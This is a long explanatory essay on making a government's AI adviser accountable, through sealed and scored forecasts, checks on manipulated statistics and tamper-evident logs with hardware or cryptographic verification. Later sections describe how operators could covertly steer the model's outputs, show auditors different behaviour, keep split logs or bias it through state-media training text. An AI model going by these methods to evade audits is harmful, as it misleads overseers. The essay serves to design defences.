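In September 2022 Britain's new chancellor (finance minister), Kwasi Kwarteng, announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without asking for a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). The OBR had already prepared a draft for him and offered to update it. After the announcement, the pound fell to a record low against the dollar, the Bank of England had to buy government bonds to calm the market, and Kwarteng lost his job three weeks later. Investors would probably have disliked so much extra borrowing in any case, but the missing forecast gave them another reason to expect the worst, and their reaction served as an informal penalty for leaving it out.

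Kwarteng had broken no law. According to the explanatory notes to the *Budget Responsibility Act 2024*, the Treasury previously did not have to submit every large measure to the OBR. The Act requires the Treasury to request a forecast before a minister announces a "fiscally significant" measure to the House of Commons. If it doesn't, the OBR must tell the Commons Treasury Committee and publish its own costing as soon as it can. The Charter sets the threshold at 1 per cent of GDP in any year, or roughly £30 billion, and counts costs separately from savings, so a £35 billion tax cut needs a forecast even if the government pays for it in full.

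The Act exempts temporary measures in an emergency, but the OBR can still publish a report if it reasonably disagrees that there is an emergency. The OBR cannot stop an announcement, and the Treasury can propose a higher threshold after publishing a draft for 28 days. Ben Zaranko of the Institute for Fiscal Studies called the law a "rather theatrical way of promising not to do another mini-budget", according to Civil Service World's *New fiscal framework becomes law as MPs back Charter for Budget Responsibility*. But it closes the gap that Kwarteng used, because a government can no longer avoid scrutiny by not asking the OBR for a forecast. A law on AI advisers could similarly let an outside body run the adviser on any major decision that the leader failed to put to the adviser.

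The OBR caused its next crisis itself on 26 November 2025, when its badly configured website let outsiders read its forecast before the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had presented her Budget. The OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned on 1 December. The two remaining committee members ran the OBR until the Treasury Committee accepted Reeves's nominee, which Angeloni reported in July 2026 in *Ex-MPC member Jonathan Haskel approved as OBR chair*. The OBR now publishes its main forecasts on the government's website, and the Treasury put the March 2026 one online for it, according to the OBR's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026). This is more secure, but the OBR now relies on the government it assesses to release its work. CBO also had a breach in November 2025, when suspected foreign hackers got into its network.

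Shortly before he resigned, Hughes took the unusual step of sending the Treasury Committee a letter with the OBR's draft figures. It showed that by 31 October, before any new measures, the OBR expected the government to meet its main borrowing rule with £4.2 billion to spare. Days after that forecast, Reeves prepared voters for tax rises by pointing to weak productivity. She denied misleading anyone and said the margin was too small. Without the letter, nobody outside the government and the OBR could have compared her account with the forecast she had seen.

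In 2026 Parliament also reduced the OBR's assessments of whether the government is keeping its budget rules from two a year to one. Reeves said this followed advice from the International Monetary Fund and would make policy more certain. The Treasury Committee's *Changes to OBR legislation* (2026) had pointed out in January that the law still required two assessments that year and that only one had taken place. The change matters less than it might because the OBR still publishes two full forecasts a year, which others can use to make the assessment themselves. The OBR says ministers did not pressure it to change its analysis in 2025–26. In October 2026, its *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing* (2026) reported that the government's margin for meeting its main rule had shrunk and was small compared with the risks.

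### Sealing and scoring an AI adviser's forecasts

A legislature could require an AI adviser to answer a list of questions every month, such as "Will the final wheat harvest be at least 25 per cent below normal?" An outside body would choose the questions and decide in advance which figures would settle each one.

The office that runs the adviser would then seal each answer and publish it on a fixed date. To seal an answer, the office could give the outside body a cryptographic fingerprint of it, which would expose any later change. The office would have to publish every answer it seals. Otherwise it could seal one forecast of a failed harvest and one of a good harvest, then publish only the one that proved right.

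The usual way to score such answers is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average of

(*q* − *o*)²

where *q* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose an adviser gives three events probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and only the first happens. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.81 and 0.64, which average 0.487. Someone who knew nothing and always answered 0.5 would score 0.25.

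The Brier score gives a forecaster no reason to shade its answers. If it believes the true probability is *p* but reports *q*, it can expect a score of

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first part depends on how uncertain the event is. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when *q* equals *p*. If an adviser estimates a 0.85 probability of a failed harvest but reports 0.55 to spare the leader, its expected score is 0.09 worse than if it had reported 0.85.

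Luck can hide a difference of that size for a while. If a rival forecaster honestly answers 0.85 to a series of such questions and the adviser answers 0.55, they need about 23 independent questions before the expected gap is twice its standard error, a common test for ruling out luck. With one national harvest a year, that means about 23 years. Separate forecasts for the forty districts would help, but less than their number suggests, because a drought hits many districts at once.

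A comply-or-explain rule would also suit an AI adviser. A leader who rejects its forecast should have to give his own probability. If he puts the chance of a failed harvest at 0.2, the adviser puts it at 0.85, and the harvest fails, his Brier score is 0.64 and the adviser's is 0.0225, where lower is better. A legislature could learn a lot from ten years of these scores, though a single result proves little.

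### How accurate AI forecasters are

In 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues built a system that searched for news and averaged several forecasts from language models. It scored 0.179 on 914 questions, against 0.149 for the crowds on forecasting websites (lower scores are better). In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from ForecastBench, which tests models on events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in their training data. After adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, the best model scored 0.101, which was better than the general public. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081. The leading models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and at that rate they would match superforecasters around the end of 2026.

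AI models are therefore accurate enough for a leader to take seriously. But ForecastBench's questions are mostly about subjects with plenty of public data, such as share prices and economic statistics, and some models receive the current prediction-market estimate, which they can repeat. A government's hardest questions often have neither plentiful public data nor a market estimate. A good public score also applies only to the configuration that was tested, so the sealed answers must come from the adviser as the cabinet uses it.

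### Where scoring fails

It is hard to judge forecasts of rare disasters by their scores. Suppose a famine has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year. An adviser that gives the correct probability every year can expect a Brier score of 0.0099, while one that always says zero can expect 0.0100. That difference is too small to notice in practice, even though the second adviser never warns of a famine. Pooling many rare events helps, because out of 200 independent events with a 2 per cent chance each, about four should happen. Another option is the logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens.

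Long-range forecasts are scored too late. Frankel found the largest bias in forecasts made three years ahead, and by the time those can be checked, a leader may have left office or won another election. The outside body could add questions that resolve sooner, such as whether this spring's rainfall will be below normal, but an adviser that answers these honestly can still be too optimistic about the next decade.

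Bad scores don't prove dishonesty either. The OBR's forecasts for 2023–24 overestimated growth and underestimated inflation, and so greatly underestimated borrowing. These errors followed the pandemic and a jump in energy prices and interest rates, but a forecaster trying to flatter the government would have made similar errors. A fairer test is to compare the adviser with outside forecasters who faced the same surprises, as the OBR now does in its yearly review of its own accuracy.

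Forecasts are hardest to score when a warning prevents the event it predicted. If the adviser gives a grain shortage a probability of 0.9 and the leader imports enough to prevent it, the adviser gets a poor score of 0.81 even though its warning was useful. It could instead make conditional forecasts, such as 0.9 without imports and 0.1 with them. But only the forecast for the chosen policy can be scored, so the adviser could exaggerate the danger of doing nothing whenever it expected the leader to act. The OBR mostly avoids this problem by basing its forecasts only on policies the government has announced, but an adviser that must compare options can't do that. Scoring forecasts of the harvest is safer than scoring forecasts of a shortage, because importing grain doesn't change how much the country grows. Even then, the score is worthless if the leader can falsify the harvest figures.

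## Manipulated statistics and other corrupted inputs

An AI adviser can give false advice even if nobody has touched it, because its conclusions depend on the figures it receives. Suppose a country's official inflation rate is 8 per cent, but prices have really risen by 24 per cent. Over the same year wages rose by 15 per cent, the central bank charged 12 per cent interest, and the money value of everything the country produced rose by 26 per cent. To work out whether workers can buy more than a year ago, the adviser divides 1.15 by 1.08. The same calculation for the other figures gives:

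| | With official inflation (8%) | With true inflation (24%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real wages | +6.5% | −7.3% |
| Real interest rate | +3.7% | −9.7% |
| Real economic growth | +16.7% | +1.6% |

Using the official inflation rate, the adviser would conclude that workers can buy more than a year ago and that interest rates are above inflation. It might recommend freezing public-sector pay and ending food subsidies, and see no reason to raise interest rates. In fact, workers can buy 7 per cent less than a year ago, and borrowers repay less in real terms than they borrowed, which encourages more borrowing and pushes prices up further. If this continues for three years and the government raises pensions by the official rate each year, pensions lose 34 per cent of their purchasing power, while the adviser reports that they have kept pace with prices.

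A sealed copy of the approved configuration would make the same mistake. Scoring the adviser's forecasts could make things worse, because a model that has learned how officials falsify the inflation rate will outscore one that forecasts prices correctly on a question such as "Will official inflation be below 10 per cent?"

### Four ways to corrupt a statistic

A government can falsify a statistic, redefine it, stop publishing it or replace the people who measure it. Falsifying it takes only a few obedient officials, but the false figure may contradict other statistics. In the example, growth of 16.7 per cent should make anyone suspicious.

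Changing a definition can make statistics misleading even if every published figure is accurate. Suppose that 10 out of 100 people who have or want jobs are unemployed, and that 4 of those 10 last looked for work more than a week ago. If the government stops counting those four as part of the workforce, the unemployment rate falls from 10 per cent to 6.3 per cent (6 out of 96). Statisticians also change definitions for good reasons, so a change alone is not proof of manipulation.

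If the government stops publishing a data series, checking for false numbers won't reveal the gap. An AI adviser may fill it with last year's figures, and its answer will look as complete as before.

Replacing the officials who compile statistics makes the numbers easier to manipulate and frightens the officials who stay. The most extreme case is the Soviet census of 1937. Stalin's government disliked the results and had the officials in charge executed, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates*.

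In January 2022 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed Sait Erdal Dinçer, the head of Turkey's statistics agency, weeks after it had reported inflation of 36 per cent for 2021, the highest in 19 years. Later that year the agency stopped publishing the average prices of individual goods in its index, so outsiders could no longer check the index item by item. The agency still reported high inflation, with the official rate reaching 85.5 per cent in October 2022, but ENAG, a group of Turkish academics, put the rate at 185 per cent. ENAG's method has critics, and without the item prices it was hard to tell which figure was closer to the truth.

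US President Donald Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, on 1 August 2025, hours after the bureau reported that the economy added only 73,000 jobs in July and cut its figures for May and June by 258,000. Trump called the data "rigged" without giving evidence, according to Legis1, a site that follows Congress. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) notes that the commissioner has no role in producing the estimates and sees them only shortly before their release. Revisions are normal, because many employers answer the bureau's survey late.

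The bureau had no confirmed head for a year. In August 2026 the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm Brett Matsumoto, a career economist who had joined the bureau in 2015 (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). Matsumoto had promised senators that career staff would approve any change of method and that the bureau would announce it in advance, with the research behind it. This promise is a good safeguard against politically convenient definitions, but it does not bind his successors.

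There is no public evidence that the bureau has falsified anything since the dismissal, but it now measures less. HR Brew (2026) reports that it lost nearly a quarter of its staff and now publishes state figures on job openings annually instead of monthly. The bureau also stopped collecting consumer prices in some parts of the country, according to the American Statistical Association. Its funding had already fallen by more than 22 per cent between 2010 and 2025, so the dismissal explains only part of the decline. Whatever the reason for the cuts, an adviser that uses these figures should report a wider margin of error than it would have a few years ago.

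### Argentina's two inflation rates

Argentina's government altered its official inflation figures for years. Inflation passed 12 per cent in 2006, and subsidies and price controls failed to bring it down. According to *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021), the government tried to find out which shops the national statistics agency, INDEC, was sampling. In January 2007 it took control of INDEC and dismissed the people who calculated the consumer price index. Official inflation stayed below 9.7 per cent that year, while the public's inflation expectations in surveys reached 30 per cent.

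The best evidence of falsification comes from Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*. From October 2007 to March 2011, his software recorded the price of every product on supermarket websites in five Latin American countries each day, about 20,000 products per shop. He averaged the price changes within each category, such as milk, and then combined the categories using the official index's weights, except in Venezuela, where he lacked the necessary detail. He compared the result with official prices for the same kinds of goods.

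In the other countries the two measures were close. Average annual inflation in Chile was 3.0 per cent in online prices and 3.2 per cent in the official figures, and in Venezuela it was 27.4 and 29.4 per cent. In Argentina it was 20.1 per cent in online prices and 8.4 per cent in the official figures.

Cavallo checked whether the gap between online and official inflation had an innocent explanation. A second supermarket, which sold only online to richer customers, also showed much higher inflation than the official index. Sampling goods under price controls would not explain the gap either, because shops raised those prices quickly when the controls ended, so over time they rose about as fast as the rest. He also copied the official basket of 45 basic foods, whose cost rose by 91 per cent online and 31 per cent in the official figures. When striking farmers blocked the roads in March 2008,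 the basket's online cost jumped, but INDEC's figure barely changed.

The official index most closely resembled one that reported a third of each day's real inflation. Cavallo therefore suspects that officials left the thousands of individual prices alone and changed the total at the end of the calculation, where only a handful of people would see the change.

Argentina's false inflation figure affected many other statistics. Using online prices, Cavallo estimated that 25.9 per cent of Argentines were poor, compared with an official 9.9 per cent. The government also needed a measure of inflation to calculate economic growth. Using its own consumer price index would have meant reporting growth of more than 10 per cent for several years, which nobody would have believed, so it used a higher rate of inflation. Few people outside economics noticed that the two official measures of inflation no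 longer matched.

Cavallo could work from the United States, out of the government's reach. In February 2011 several economists inside Argentina received letters that imposed large fines and threatened them with jail if they kept publishing their own estimates. Most gave in, and seven provinces announced that they would stop publishing theirs. Cavallo thinks the government probably meant to hide a rise in inflation that it expected to be brief, and then found it harder each year to admit the lie. Despite pressure from the International Monetary Fund, the government kept publishing false figures until 2015, when the opposition won the presidency.

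### Checking growth from space

Online prices revealed false figures in one country's index. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates*, looked for false figures worldwide by comparing reported economic growth with night-time light recorded by satellites. Light is a useful check because richer places use more of it and a statistics office cannot alter the satellite images.

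Light is only a rough measure of output, and a farming economy may grow without becoming much brighter. So Martinez did not assume that GDP and light should grow at the same rate. He asked whether the relation between them differs between democracies and autocracies. In simplified form, his equation is

ln(GDP) = *a* ln(*L*) + *b* *A* ln(*L*) + other terms

where *L* is the amount of light and *A* measures how autocratic the country is, here from 0 to 1. The other terms remove lasting differences between countries, changes that affect all countries in the same year, and any direct effect of autocracy on GDP. If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.1, then 10 per cent more light goes with about 3 per cent more GDP in the freest countries and 4 per cent in the least free. On Martinez's interpretation, the extra point is exaggeration.

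Using data for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, Luis Martínez estimated that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35 per cent, so that real growth of 2 per cent is reported as 2.7 per cent. At those rates, an economy that grew by 49 per cent over twenty years would appear to have grown by 70 per cent.

Autocracies might differ in some other way that explains the gap, such as faster electrification or a shift from farming to industry, but an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates* (Martinez 2017), tested several explanations of this kind and found that they did not account for it. The gap was also larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate, in years of low growth and before elections. Among poor countries, it appeared only after they had become too rich to qualify for certain aid and so no longer gained from a low GDP. It appeared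 in investment and government spending, which statisticians calculate largely from the government's own records, but not in exports and imports, which trading partners also count. It is hard to think of an innocent cause that would produce all these patterns.

The size of the overstatement is less certain. The earlier version, with fewer years of data, put it at 15 to 30 per cent in the most autocratic countries. The satellite data also have faults. Gibson, an economist at the University of Waikato, points out that the older satellites blurred their images, lacked calibration and could not register increases in places that were already very bright. He found that newer satellite data predicted GDP much better across European regions. If autocracies concentrated their growth in a few bright cities, the old satellites would miss some of it, and honest GDP figures would look inflated. Martinez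 also tested for this and still found the gap.

Satellite evidence on single countries can conflict. Martinez's earlier version put China among the countries with the largest excess, but *China's GDP Growth May be Understated* (Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin, 2018) used night lights to weigh other Chinese economic indicators and found signs that growth was higher than the government reported. The method provides good evidence that autocracies as a group exaggerate growth, but it can't prove that a particular government did so in a particular year. An adviser that cut every autocracy's reported growth rate by a quarter would underestimate growth in countries that report honestly and still overestimate it in those that exaggerate most.

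### What people hide and what states publish

Data can mislead an adviser even if no official falsifies it. When a state punishes dissent, people hide their opinions, so the text and behaviour an AI model learns from contain less information about what they think. Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, called this a "digital dictator's dilemma", an AI version of the older problem that rulers stay ignorant because people are afraid to tell them the truth.

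Suppose 40 per cent of farmers in one region are angry about grain policy, but only 10 per cent of the angry ones dare to complain online. In another region 10 per cent are angry, and 40 per cent of those complain. In both regions 4 per cent of farmers complain, so a model can't use the complaints to distinguish the angrier region from the calmer one. Collecting ten times as many posts would only make the 4 per cent estimate more precise.

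Yang tested the idea on censorship by scoring 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, with a model that a Chinese company used to judge political sensitivity, according to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023). The AI's accuracy fell as earlier censorship and repression increased, and it fell further in crises, when people began to reveal what they really thought. More data did not easily fix the problem, but text from freer countries helped, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes*. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how people also replace forbidden words with puns and words that sound alike, and keep inventing new substitutes.

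Yang's experiment concerned a system that sorts posts, and an adviser that forecasts unrest would have other evidence, such as food prices, strikes and police reports. But the adviser's worst errors would probably also come in a crisis, because it would have learned from years in which most people kept quiet. The ruler could not fix this by telling it to be more cautious. Lian explains in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that a lower threshold for calling someone a threat catches more real opponents but also flags more innocent people, who may turn against the regime, while a higher threshold misses real threats.

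Language models learn from published text, and state media keep publishing when citizens fall silent. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a public collection of training text and found 3.1 million Chinese-language documents that matched media scripted or curated by the Chinese state. These made up 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language documents, but the share reached 24 per cent among some groups of documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

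To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues gave an open model, Llama 2, extra training on it. After as few as 6,400 documents, the retrained model's answers in Chinese were more pro-government than the original's nearly 80 per cent of the time. The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they asked these models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Human raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government in 75 per cent of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models' answers were also more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This result is only a correlation, but the training experiment shows one way it could arise.

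The mix of state media in AI training text is also changing. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from web text that developers use for training. They separated independent outlets, such as the BBC, from those whose content the state controls. Controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. The latest jump came mainly because independent publishers blocked the programs that collect web pages, while most controlled outlets did not. Independent and controlled state media together still made up only about 0.2 per cent of all English pages, so the effect on most English answers is probably small. They made up 17.8 per cent of Uyghur pages, and more than half of that came from controlled outlets.

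State media can influence an adviser more directly if the adviser looks up articles when it answers. Li and colleagues asked four models which country owned each of 251 disputed territories and gave them articles from the claimants' state media. The answers shifted towards the claims of the country whose articles the models received, especially when the articles were in English and so aimed at foreigners. Mixing articles from all the claimants made the answers more consistent across languages but reduced their agreement with Wikipedia. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less affected. Even so, a cabinet that lets its adviser search only the national news agency should expect the advice to reflect the agency's opinions.

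### Comparing figures that ought to agree

Independent measurement is the most useful defence, and it has become much cheaper. One researcher with a computer tracked Argentina's prices from abroad, and an AI adviser's staff could collect online prices, satellite images, electricity use and trading partners' customs records every day. They should vary the sources, because a government that knows which ones they use can put pressure on them, as Argentina's government tried to do with the shops INDEC surveyed.

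Software can run discrepancy tests, which flag official figures that differ too much from independent ones. In Cavallo's four comparison countries, average official inflation and inflation measured from online prices differed by no more than about 2 percentage points, while in Argentina the gap was nearly 12. A rule that raised an alarm when the annual rates differed by more than 5 points for six months would have flagged Argentina and left the other countries some room for honest differences. The test must compare the levels of the two rates, because Argentina's official rate rose and fell with the online one, and a test that checked only whether they moved together would have found nothing wrong.

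Another test compares rankings. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) ranks cities each year by reported GDP and by night light, and treats a mismatch between the two rankings as a sign of manipulation. In the wheat example, the ten districts with false reports would rank far higher in the ministry's figures than in satellite images of their fields. If the official had raised all forty reports by the same amount, the ranking would not change and this test would miss the manipulation, so the adviser needs both kinds.

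When an alarm casts doubt on an official figure, it would be safer for the adviser to show both the official figure and the alternative, with what each implies, than to replace the official one automatically. Multiplying Argentina's official inflation rate by three would have worked well in 2010 but gone badly wrong once officials stopped manipulating it. In the opening example, the adviser could report that real wages rose by 6.5 per cent if official inflation is right and fell by 7.3 per cent if online prices are, and recommend no pay freeze until someone has explained the difference.

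Each important figure should also carry a source label that names who measured it, who can dismiss that person and when the method last changed. For news, the adviser could use the ratings in State Media Monitor, the database from which Li and colleagues took theirs. A label only shows who controls a source, and a controlled outlet can still report a flood accurately. Labels also don't cover the text a model was trained on. Developers can filter that text, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes for Russian state propaganda. It argues that Russian law has suppressed other views on some topics, so web text on them doesn't reflect what Russians really think. A ruler's engineers could use the same technique to remove the critical press. An easier check is to ask the adviser the same question in the national language and in several others, which doesn't require access to the training data.

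Old versions of the data help an adviser deal with changed definitions and missing series. If an archive keeps the individual answers to the employment survey, anyone with access can calculate this year's unemployment under last year's definition. Most differences between versions will be honest revisions, like the 258,000-job revision that Trump found suspicious, so the adviser should check whether a revision follows the agency's published schedule and method before treating it as a warning sign. The adviser should also report when a series it used last year has disappeared. The archive needs a copy somewhere the government can't delete it.

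### Who chooses the sources and who knows the truth

These defences fail if the leader can remove the independent sources from the adviser's list, and the UAE has not said who approves the list for its own adviser. Neither the leader's office nor the statistics agency should control the list alone, because the agency's figures are among those that need checking.

A sensible rule would make it easier to add a source than to remove one. The central bank, the legislature or the opposition could each add a labelled source, while removing one would require agreement from several of them and a published reason. The leader's allies could respond by adding hundreds of friendly outlets, so the adviser should not judge a claim by how many articles repeat it. The rule also requires bodies that can refuse the leader, since under an autocrat they might all approve the same list.

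A ruler who orders false statistics may still want true ones for himself, and there are some hints that Argentina's government had them. In 2011 and 2012 it raised the minimum wage by about 25 per cent a year, which makes little sense if inflation was below 10 per cent but fits Cavallo's estimates well. This is weak evidence, because wage negotiators could have learned about prices from any supermarket. The false index is better evidence, because it stayed at roughly a third of real inflation month after month, and somebody probably had to keep measuring the real rate to achieve that. That person may not have told the president, however.

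Other rulers seem to have been misled by their own officials. Martinez cites evidence that Chinese provincial officials exaggerated growth in their reports to the national government. If so, Beijing received false figures that it had not ordered. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, reportedly told the American ambassador in 2007 that he distrusted GDP figures and instead watched electricity use, rail freight and bank lending in his province. Even a senior official with access to government reports had to look for numbers that nobody had thought to falsify. Economists combined Li's three measures into a "Li Keqiang index", and VoxEU's *Measuring and mis-measuring Chinese growth* describes how night lights can help determine how much weight to give each one.

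Keeping a private set of true figures is also risky for a ruler, because the staff who compile it know how large the lie is. An AI adviser could reduce that risk by letting the ruler employ fewer such staff. One trusted administrator could connect the model to the true figures when the ruler asks a question and to the published ones when his ministers do. The weights and the system prompt would be the same both times, so the ministers could discover the switch only from a record of which data the adviser used for each answer.

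## Records that show whether the adviser was altered

A record of the data behind each answer would normally be stored on the ruler's computers, where his staff could edit it as easily as they switched the data. Cryptographers have designed logs in which such edits can be detected.

### How a tamper-evident log works

The basic tool is a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short number, typically 32 bytes long. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one. In the wheat example, an administrator added a sentence about the food security programme to the system prompt and deleted it after the meeting. If the office hashes the prompt whenever the adviser answers, the hash changes once the sentence is added and returns to its old value once it is deleted. Anyone who compared the hashes from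 before, during and after the meeting would know that somebody had changed the prompt for the meeting, but not what the change was.

Each log entry should also carry a digital signature, which the signer makes with a secret key and anyone can check with a matching public key. The entry would give the hash, the time and the name of the person who approved the change. The signer can't easily disown a signed entry, and nobody else can alter it without invalidating the signature, though the entry could still be false.

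Signatures don't stop the office from deleting a whole entry. For that it needs a Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle invented in 1979. The office hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash is left, the root. With four entries whose hashes are *h*₁ to *h*₄, and *H* for the hash function,

root = *H*( *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂), *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄) )

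Changing any old entry changes the root, so an outsider who saved yesterday's 32-byte root can detect later tampering with yesterday's log, however long the log is.

The office can prove that a particular entry is in the log without showing the others. For entry 3, it supplies *h*₄ and *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂). The outsider hashes entry 3, combines the result with the two supplied hashes and checks that the answer equals the root. This is called an inclusion proof, and it grows by one hash each time the log doubles. A log of 2²⁰ entries, or about a million, needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, a total of 640 bytes, while a list of all the hashes would take more than 33 million bytes. A minister could check on a phone that the forecast he received is the one in the log.

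A consistency proof shows that today's log only adds to yesterday's. Suppose the log had four entries yesterday and has eight today. Yesterday's root should be the hash of the left half of today's tree, so the office supplies the hash of the right half and the outsider hashes the two together. If the result differs from today's root, someone has rewritten the first four entries. Proofs for other log lengths need a few more hashes.

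The office could still cheat by keeping two logs. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi et al., 2026) describes how an operator can show different histories to different readers (a split view) or present an old but valid version of the log (a rollback). Independent witnesses make this much harder. Each witness keeps the latest root and signs the next one only if the consistency proof between them holds. If there are five witnesses and readers require three signatures, two conflicting roots need six signatures in total, so at least one witness must have signed both, and those signatures would prove it. If readers require four, at least three witnesses must have signed both. The witnesses could include a court, a university and an opposition party, and they never need to see the log's contents.

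Engineers have used such logs for years. Since 2018, Chrome has required new website certificates to appear in public logs built on Merkle trees.

### What the log has to cover

A hash of the weights may seem enough to identify an AI model, but Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, explains why it doesn't identify the adviser. At each step, a language model gives every possible next word a score. Other software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a word, and that software can add a bonus to some of the scores first:

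*P′*(*w*) ∝ *P*(*w*) × exp(λ*s*(*w*))

Here *P*(*w*) is the model's own probability for the word *w*, *s*(*w*) is the bonus and λ sets its strength. Suppose the model gives "fail" a probability of 0.70 and "recover" 0.30 after "The harvest will". A total bonus of 1.5 for "recover" multiplies the 0.30 by about 4.5. After the software rescales the two numbers to add up to one, "recover" has a probability of 0.66. The adviser now usually forecasts a recovery, although its weights and system prompt, and therefore their hashes, have not changed.

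Camargo proves that, for a given question, an operator can produce any set of probabilities in this way, as long as the model already gives every word involved some chance. Someone who sees only the answers therefore can't tell whether the operator steered the model or retrained it. A comparison with a sealed copy could reveal a difference but not its cause. An operator can also steer the model only on certain subjects or for certain users, so an auditor might get honest answers while the ministers do not. Camargo has no evidence that any major provider secretly steers its model for political or commercial ends. But the technique is mature, and some developers already adjust word probabilities at large scale to add hidden watermarks to AI text.

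The log therefore needs a commitment, such as a hash, to everything that could change an answer:

| What to commit | A change it would expose |
|---|---|
| Weights | Fine-tuning on examples that play down shortages |
| System prompt | A temporary instruction to support the food programme |
| Sources, and the documents used for each answer | Removing the satellite images |
| Filters | Blocking answers that contain "famine" |
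| Sampling settings, including the random seed | Trying seeds until one gives a comforting answer |
| Runtime steering | A bonus for hopeful words |
| The software that runs the model | Code that turns steering off during an audit |
| Every question and answer, numbered | Keeping one answer out of five |

Camargo proposes a similar list and adds a time stamp, since the same model can behave differently on two dates.

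The office should hash the source data when it arrives and again when the model receives it. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, suggests this for public agencies that use AI to assess grant applications, so that an auditor can check whether anyone altered an application in between. The forty district officers in the wheat example could also sign their own harvest reports. An official who wanted to replace ten reports would then have to persuade ten officers to sign false figures, and any of them could refuse and keep the evidence.

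The office should also log each answer before the leader reads it. Otherwise, he can ask five times and have the office log only the answer he likes. Shiina and colleagues built a system that prevents a similar trick with private data. It sends a user's information to an outsider only after the log has confirmed an entry with the exact contents, the recipient and the reason. An AI adviser could likewise release each answer only after the log has confirmed a numbered entry for it, so a leader who asked five times would leave five entries.

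### Checking that the log matches the machine

The log might describe the approved configuration correctly while a different computer writes the answers. Hardware attestation is the most practical way to rule this out. It uses an enclave, a protected part of a processor that encrypts its memory and keeps out even the computer's owner. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software and settings inside it and signs a report of the result with a key that the manufacturer controls. The report must include a new random number from the verifier, so the operator can't reuse an old report. The verifier then compares the hash with the approved one. The chip hashes only what is in the enclave at the start, so the approved software must hash anything it loads later, such as a new system prompt.

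The cost depends heavily on the hardware. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a small, compressed model in an Amazon enclave for $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The same model, uncompressed, cost $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip. Most of the difference came from having to use general-purpose processors, and the enclave itself only about doubled the cost. Some newer graphics chips have their own enclaves. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) puts the overhead on one of these, Nvidia's H100, at about 20 per cent. Logging adds very little overhead. When Shiina and colleagues tested their system on an H100, making a log entry before each disclosure lengthened an AI agent's tasks by 0.44 per cent.

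Attestation requires trust in the chip's manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues cite several successful attacks on enclaves, and a government that hosts its own adviser can tamper with the chips undisturbed. The researchers suggest running the system on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each reader can choose which manufacturer to trust. But a flaw in any of that hardware could then leak the secrets.

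Recomputation, which means rerunning the question on a sealed copy of the model, does not rely on the chip. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, notes that this works well if the verifier has the weights, the full text and the random seed, which customers of a commercial model never have. A law could give all of these to a court or a legislature's evaluator, who would have to keep them secret. Each check takes about as much computation as producing the answer did.

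Rerunning a model rarely gives an identical result, because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. One such difference can change a word, and then every word after it. Guo and colleagues therefore make the reference model follow the words that the deployed model chose, and measure how much the two models' scores differ at each word. The differences are small and predictable if the two models are the same, and usually much larger if the deployed model was substituted.

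With cryptographic proofs, the operator publishes a commitment to the model and later supplies a mathematical proof that this model produced a given answer. Anyone can check the proof without a trusted chip or access to the model's weights, but making one is slow. According to Song, the most efficient earlier system takes 71 to 93 times as long to prove an answer as a fast commercial set-up takes to read the question, and it proves the result for a simplified version of the model.

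Guo and colleagues reduce the computation by proving the answers to only a few thousand random requests, which slows the whole service by about 1 per cent. Even if each check caught only 1 per cent of false answers, 3,000 checks would have a 95 per cent chance of exposing a company that cheats on a tenth of its requests. Random checks would probably miss a single false forecast, but a cabinet asks far fewer questions than a company's customers do, so its auditor could check every important answer.

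Song's method samples the computation behind a single answer and is designed to catch companies that save money by secretly running a cheaper model. Making a proof took 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, far smaller than any a cabinet would want, although an ordinary computer could check the proof in about 10 milliseconds. Song acknowledges that at the default settings, an operator could replace almost half the words in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth makes the proof take 6.6 times as much computation, and an operator could still change "fail" to "recover". The method is better at catching a changed system prompt, because the published commitment covers the prompt.

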